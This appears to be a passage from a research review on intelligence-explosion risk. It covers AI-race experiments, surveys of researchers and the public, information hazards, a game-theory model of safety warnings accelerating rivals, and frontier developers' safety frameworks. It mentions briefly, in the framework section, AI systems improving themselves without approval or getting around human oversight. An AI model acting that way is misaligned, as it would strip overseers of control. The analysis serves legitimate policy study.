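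The players face different pressures and stakes from real decision-makers. A participant in the online experiment decided alone, in a session of about 20 minutes, with a few pounds at stake. The head of an AI company has to deal with investors, staff, regulators and the law, and can watch rivals for years. A real leader would have far more to lose in a disaster than a player, but also far more to gain by winning, so it is hard to say whether games make people look too reckless or too careful. RAND's former officials know how government works, but their decisions in a game cannot lose them an election or kill anyone.

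Experiments are most useful when researchers change one rule at a time. The obvious next step is to repeat the online race with a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, and to randomly assign players to different levels of risk. Researchers could also vary how quickly players find out that a rival has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can first become harder and then easier as detection gets faster, but nobody knows whether real people would behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest similar tests of monitoring, legal liability and coordinated slowdowns.

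Such tests could show how people respond to a danger that the rules define exactly, but real leaders have to judge how dangerous AI is and how much the winner of a race would gain. RAND's players heard the same briefings and still disagreed on both questions, and so recommended opposite policies towards China. To predict what a real company or government would do, researchers would also need to know what its leaders believe about these questions.

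## Surveys and interviews on attitudes to the risk

The most detailed study of what AI researchers think about an intelligence explosion is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and other companies.

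Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 that regulators and human understanding would fall behind. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits such as a shortage of compute. At least 11 therefore had such doubts and still counted automated research among the most severe and urgent risks.

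Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, but this number is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. By either count, more participants expected these systems to be kept internal than to be released publicly.

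The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released system would also help competitors. Another was that compute used to serve customers is not available for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants in ten interviews raised the opposing argument that companies must release their best products because they need revenue to satisfy their investors.

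### The split between companies and universities

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Participants offered several explanations for this split, and whom to believe depends on which explanation is right.

Company researchers may know more. One said that every couple of years they had seen colleagues' objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. But companies also attract people who already believe in transformative AI, so the belief may have come before the experience. Sceptics added that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

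Decades of broken promises about AI have made academics wary, and peer review rewards criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics might fear losing funding, whereas company leaders encouraged staff to discuss the subject. If academics keep quiet for these reasons, their published work will make them look more sceptical than they are.

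Former company researchers offer a weak test. They have inside experience and no longer depend on the company for a salary, but there were only four of them, and their views were mixed. A better test would be to compare the same people's views before and after they move between universities and companies.

### Red lines and transparency

The participants disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. An example is a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval. Even supporters saw problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare". Others worried that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to achieve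 anything.

Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. They suggested requiring companies to report their progress in automating research and to reveal more about the systems they use internally. Transparency may be easier to agree on because it does not commit anyone to stopping, and people can support it while disagreeing about what governments should do with the information.

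### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 (about 14%) took part. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. People who already thought about the risk were therefore probably overrepresented, although the team also looked for dissenters. Even if the sample had been random, finding that 20 of the 25 held a view would be compatible with about 59% to 93% of all researchers holding it.

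The analysis also involved a lot of judgement. One author read the transcripts and decided how to group the answers, and nobody independently repeated the work to check the grouping. The team used Claude to classify each transcript for the charts of participants' positions. The study is therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many people gave each one.

### Surveys of AI authors

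Much larger surveys exist, but they are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The journal article came out in October 2025, but the researchers answered before AI agents did much research. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, appears not to have run a newer one.

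In one question, researchers rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both years, the median researcher chose "even chance", meaning 41% to 60%.

Researchers also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Researchers in 2023 therefore took a fast explosion seriously but thought a slower acceleration was more likely.

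Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group about the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

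Forecasts of when AI would surpass people were even less consistent. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but in every *occupation* only by 2116. Forecasts also depended on the question's format. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave dates half as far away as people asked for probabilities for fixed years.

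Non-response could also distort the results, because only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 20% of non-respondents would have said the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be 24%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in advance, and found no sign of a large one. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners did not dominate the sample.

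*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median estimate was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median for a similar question. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

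### Expert forecasts of faster AI research

In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, with a two-year period before 2029 bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress included both better algorithms and more compute. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

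The two groups nearly agreed when they assumed that AI could outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. But they still disagreed about the consequences. Experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. Superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times as fast. The medians could easily change because there were so few participants. Still, the disagreement resembles the one between Chan and colleagues and those who expect society to slow AI's effects.

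The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked with METR on that pilot, also runs a larger panel called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP repeatedly surveys leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff from frontier developers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

In mid-2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress until 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. These figures are not comparable with those from the survey of AI authors, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

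Experts on the panel have sometimes expected too little progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Similarly, in spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

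The panel's record is a reason for caution about its longer forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected most panellists to agree by 2050 that AGI existed, if they ever agreed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Anyone could answer that survey, and the group is best known for the *AI 2027* scenario, so the respondents were probably more likely to expect fast progress.

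*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that one LEAP question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer, but the institute reported the results as the probability of each scenario. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, had said that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The institute later corrected the wording.

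### Public opinion

Polls suggest that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) with an Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

| Pace of AI development | Pew, February 2026 | Associated Press, October 2026 |
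|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not reported |

Pew offered a "not sure" option, which may have drawn people away from "about right" and "too slow". The share who answered "too fast" was almost the same in both polls.

Answers about extinction depend much more on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. But only 27% agreed that AI was *likely* to cause human extinction in a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Someone who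 puts the chance of extinction at 10% could consistently be concerned, see a moderate risk and still say that extinction is unlikely.

The choice of options also affects support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement that superhuman AI was safe, or never to build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. When Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" AI and offered slowing down as a separate option, 47% chose it and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which tested different wordings on 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred safety measures to either a ban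 or no regulation.

None of this shows that the public accepts the argument for an intelligence explosion. The Future of Life Institute's fuller analysis (2025) found that few Americans expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. In LEAP's surveys, the public expected slower progress than the experts did but was less optimistic about AI's effects. Many people seem to want tighter control of AI for reasons that have little to do with recursive self-improvement.

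### Views outside the United States

All of these polls covered Americans, and the evidence on attitudes elsewhere is thin. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that when he raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it was impossible or years away. He said Chinese AI companies focus on applications and profit. Other participants reported similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. These are the impressions of a few people, and Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative.

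By contrast, in Grace and colleagues' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. But this result is for Asia as a whole rather than China, many of these researchers may now work in other countries, and people can expect powerful AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

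Better evidence from China would be valuable because a pause may depend on its leaders' beliefs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing state is harder to persuade. Chinese officials who doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible might feel less pressure to race towards one, but would also see less reason to sign an agreement to prevent it.

### From attitudes to conduct

People who think the risk is high may still work on AI. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone with such views might stay at an AI company to make it safer, or because they think it would build the technology without them anyway,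 so the estimate alone does not show why they stay.

Grace and colleagues found a similar gap among researchers in general. In 2023, 54% rated the problem of advanced AI doing "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" as very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, but only 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would.

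Voters' priorities are a further obstacle. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may still care about it, since they could choose only two issues, but politicians have less reason to act on a concern that does not decide votes.

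Most surveys also leave out the conditions that game theory suggests are crucial. Asking researchers whether AI is dangerous does not show whether they would support a pause if their rivals paused too, or what proof they would need. Respondents are rarely the executives and officials who would make the decision. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, participants' general attitude to risk did not predict how recklessly they played.

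In LEAP's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People's reactions to AI may be harder to predict than AI itself, though. In the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025, forecasters were about right on AI test scores but overestimated public attention to AI.

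## Whether drawing attention to the risk lowers it

People who warn about an intelligence explosion usually hope for more caution, more safety research and better regulation. But anyone who believes that AI could soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may also conclude that it could make its owners rich or let one country dominate the rest. Warnings might therefore slow AI development or lead more companies and countries to race to build powerful AI.

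Recent history fits both claims. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. A year later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Neither the summit nor the proposal shows what would have happened if nobody had warned of the risk.

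### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A general idea can be hazardous even without technical details. For example, once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, a capable team is more likely to try to build one and succeed.

Drawing attention to an idea can be hazardous even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and a public debate about society's greatest weaknesses helps them choose. Discussing the intelligence explosion could therefore add to the risk even though Good published the idea in 1965. Secrecy can also backfire, because a rival who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

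A *signalling hazard* arises when communication reveals something about the communicator. In Bostrom's example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots in order to protect their reputations. A PhD student described this problem to Field and colleagues, saying that people who discuss an intelligence explosion risk derision.

Bostrom accepts that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, but hopes that it reduces the risk on balance. He catalogued the ways information can cause harm but did not estimate how common or serious they are. His examples of attackers also fit AI imperfectly, because a terrorist who learns that a virus could kill millions has a reason to seek it, whereas a developer who learns that they would probably lose control of superintelligence has a reason not to build it. Warnings are most likely to backfire with people who believe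 that AI will be powerful but not that it will be hard to control.

### A model of warnings and rivals

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the software. But competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such weaknesses. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had warned in 2023 that a company might learn from a rival's safety results that it was falling behind, and cut its own safety work to catch up.

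Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models two laboratories, the first of which has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders take precautions, and the rival then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. The warning proves that the danger is real, which makes acceleration riskier for the rival too. But it also suggests that the first laboratory is advanced, because advanced laboratories produce such findings more often, and the rival has more to gain from accelerating if the first laboratory is advanced and still close enough to catch.

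Suppose that:

- 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories (*q* = 0.6).
- The rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the sender is advanced (*u* = 0.4).
- If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 (*K*<sub>H</sub>) and any other laboratory loses 1 (*K*<sub>L</sub>), because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead.
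- Publishing a warning brings the laboratory a benefit of 1.4 (*b*).
- Publishing also has a cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4 (*C*).

In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after some warnings and not others. If it ignored every warning, both kinds of laboratory would publish whenever the cost was below 1.4. Advanced laboratories would then send 60% of warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate. If it accelerated after every warning, advanced laboratories would never publish, because they would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Warnings would then come only from laboratories that were not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

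How often it does so depends on a threshold, the benefit at which the rival would accelerate after every warning:

**Threshold = K<sub>H</sub> + (1 − q)u(K<sub>H</sub> − K<sub>L</sub>)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8**

The actual benefit is 1.4, half of this, so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 1 by publishing, so it publishes only if the cost is below 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. Other laboratories expect to lose 0.5, so they publish if the cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5% of the time.

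Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced laboratories make 600 and publish 60, while the others make 400 and publish 90. Advanced laboratories therefore publish 60 of the 150 warnings, or 40%, which is exactly the share at which the rival is indifferent between accelerating and waiting. If the rival never reacted, laboratories would publish 350 warnings. Because they fear its reaction, they withhold more than half of these, and a disproportionate share of the withheld warnings come from the laboratories with the most advanced systems.

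### When warnings make an accident less likely

Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident in Ding's model if the laboratory gains nothing from publishing except a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. Publishing uses the laboratory's resources and may shrink its lead, so it will publish only if the help to defenders outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. Its willingness to publish is therefore evidence that the warning does more good than harm.

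Subsidies can break this link, because a laboratory may then publish a warning for the money even if doing so increases the risk. To extend the example, suppose an accident would cost the laboratory 100, a warning reduces the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points, and an accelerating rival raises it by 1 point. The safety benefit to the laboratory is then 0.6, and any further benefit has to come from a subsidy. The table shows the effect of different subsidies.

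| Subsidy | Dangerous findings published | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accidents per 100,000 dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 21% | −25 |
| 0.24 | 9% | 30% | −27 |
| 0.80 | 15% | 50% | −15 |
| 1.08 | 18% | 60% | 0 |
| 1.36 | 21% | 70% | +21 |

A small subsidy helps because laboratories ignore the harm an accident would do to others, and so publish too little. Above a subsidy of 0.24, the extra acceleration does more harm than the extra warnings prevent, and above 1.08 it would be safer if nobody could publish warnings. A regulator that looked only at the number and quality of warnings would still think the subsidy was working well, because advanced laboratories send 40% of the warnings in every row.

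A confidential way to tell defenders about a danger could help. In one of Ding's examples, laboratories can choose between a public warning and a confidential report that reaches fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories choose the confidential report, and the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

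The guarantee that unsubsidised warnings are safe depends on the laboratory bearing both the risk that a warning reduces and the risk that it increases. A company that issued a warning to protect its own customers, while a faster rival endangered everyone else, might do more harm than good. Publicity can also act as a subsidy if a warning attracts investors or customers. The model covers only verified evidence of a specific danger that defenders can act on, so it does not apply to a chief executive's general statement that AI might kill everyone.

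Ding found no public evidence of whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But companies sometimes react quickly to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI has said it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Three leading AI companies had founders who took the dangers of superintelligence seriously. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and in 2011 called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email later made public in a lawsuit that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from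 developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's speed alarmed some of its researchers, who left a few years later to found Anthropic.

Altman also wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

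Concern about AI does not reliably keep people out of the race to build it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Their reasoning resembles Tan's saviour premium, in which each developer enters the race or speeds up because it expects to be safer than its rivals.

This history is much weaker evidence that warnings increased the overall risk. Better chips and larger datasets were making neural networks more useful throughout this period, and Google had its own AI research group before it bought DeepMind in 2014. Without the warnings, other people might have founded similar companies a year or two later, perhaps with less interest in safety. The three companies also trained many safety researchers and paid for much of their work, which must be weighed against any harm from a faster race.

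Looking only at famous companies also biases the comparison, because it leaves out people who read the same warnings and decided against a career in AI. Founders' accounts of their own motives are not neutral, because wanting to save the world sounds better than wanting money or prestige. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky was partly a jab at a critic. There is good evidence that concern about the risk influenced who started these companies and how they justified doing so, but nobody has shown how much later advanced AI would have arrived without that concern.

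### The rhetoric of a race

Talk of an AI race might encourage a real one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the rhetoric and a race itself, including conflict and pressure to cut corners on safety. They recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected national ambitions, such as China's, and real competition for researchers, and they suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

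The stag hunt described earlier shows how rhetoric could do this. If the chance of disaster is 20% and *p* is the probability that the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 0.8*p* on average and pausing is worth −2.6*p*, so building is better when *p* is above about 56%. A politician could therefore start a race just by persuading the government that China was 60% likely to build, rather than 50%. China might then build in response, which would make the prediction come true.

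Transformer traces how American technology companies have used the idea. In 2017, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes similar arguments by US politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation rather than "European-style regulations".

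The evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence is weaker than this rhetoric suggests. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and published plans may leave out secret programmes.

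Warnings about an intelligence explosion probably contributed to the rhetoric about competing with China. According to the publication Transformer, some US officials came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Organisations that shaped their thinking received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer, whose main funder is the same foundation, does not show that the officials would have ignored China without those warnings. People can also use this rhetoric without fearing AI itself. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, has argued against safety regulation on the grounds that China's global dominance is the greatest risk.

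### Experiments with messages to the public

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated each kind of outcome.

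Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Headlines about existential risk had an inconsistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). The drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms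 than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, but their experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. A person can rate both risks as high, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Discussion of extinction could therefore crowd out other subjects in parliament without changing anyone's ratings.

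People who become concerned may also still not act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. This could explain why some American voters think AI is likely to cause extinction but don't name it among their top two issues. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the researchers recommend emphasising jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. But campaigns about jobs may lead to employment laws that would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

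These experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings draw people into the race to build superintelligence, because the participants were members of the public. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would show investors, executives or officials different messages about superintelligence and ask how much they would spend on building it, on safety and on persuading rivals to slow down. The researchers could also test whether the same facts lead to different choices when the message emphasises a shared danger instead of a prize.

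### Whether company warnings are marketing

Altman described Anthropic's April announcement as "fear-based marketing". Many critics make the same charge against the whole industry, including OpenAI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) take a similar view. Marx adds that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors.

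Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. His targets include Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there. Jones is right that journalists often repeat probabilities of extinction without asking where they came from. He goes too far when he says that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR, in an outside assessment, attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though this does not establish how likely extinction is.

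The charge of marketing is hard to apply to people who warn without a product to sell. Bostrom, Good and Yudkowsky described the danger long before anyone could profit from it, and Coxon had left his job. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction as a fantasy but values his account because it shows what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. A sincere belief can still be wrong, and people may find it easier to believe something that benefits their employer.

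Companies that fear regulation have more often played down the dangers of their products than exaggerated them. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. AI companies could use this tactic especially well, because they employ many of the experts who understand the technology best and nobody can prove beforehand that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Their lobbyists might also use the arguments of honest sceptics. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". It would be a mistake to infer insincerity from his career or from Hubinger's salary.

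Alarm and doubt can therefore both serve commercial interests, so a company's motives don't show whether the danger is real. Motives are more useful for predicting the effects of a warning. In Ding's model, a company that profits from the publicity may issue warnings that speed up its rivals more than they help defenders. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it accepts losses or constraints that publicity is unlikely to make up for, such as delaying a profitable model or supporting rules that would bind it.

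## What companies and their staff have done

Delaying a profitable model is better evidence of a company's priorities than warnings about AI alone. In 2026, frontier developers rewrote their safety promises, paused some of their training and called for slower progress. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

### Automated research as a safety threshold

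OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if its models acquire them. All three include the automation of AI research. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026.

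| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
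| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a reasoned case that the model is safe before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic | Progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause | No automatic pause |

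Only OpenAI's higher threshold calls for a halt, and its test of speed is hard to meet. A company whose progress became four times as fast would be well past Anthropic's threshold but would not reach OpenAI's unless it also had a superhuman research scientist.

Companies' internal use of models matters because an intelligence explosion could happen before any of the models involved are released to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

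Two of the frameworks also depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind says its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. These clauses make the frameworks less reliable in a race, when rivals are most likely to skip safeguards.

### Anthropic's dropped promise and conditional offer

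Anthropic's policy used to rule out training any model before the company could be sure that its safeguards were good enough. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Anthropic said political and competitive conditions had changed, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to being transparent and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

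Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careless developer may build the most powerful systems if a careful one stops. But such a promise should withstand competitive pressure, and Anthropic gave it up when keeping it was becoming expensive. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the trillions of dollars to be made from AI as a "trap" that makes restraint very difficult, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

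In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic expected this to do little except change which company led.

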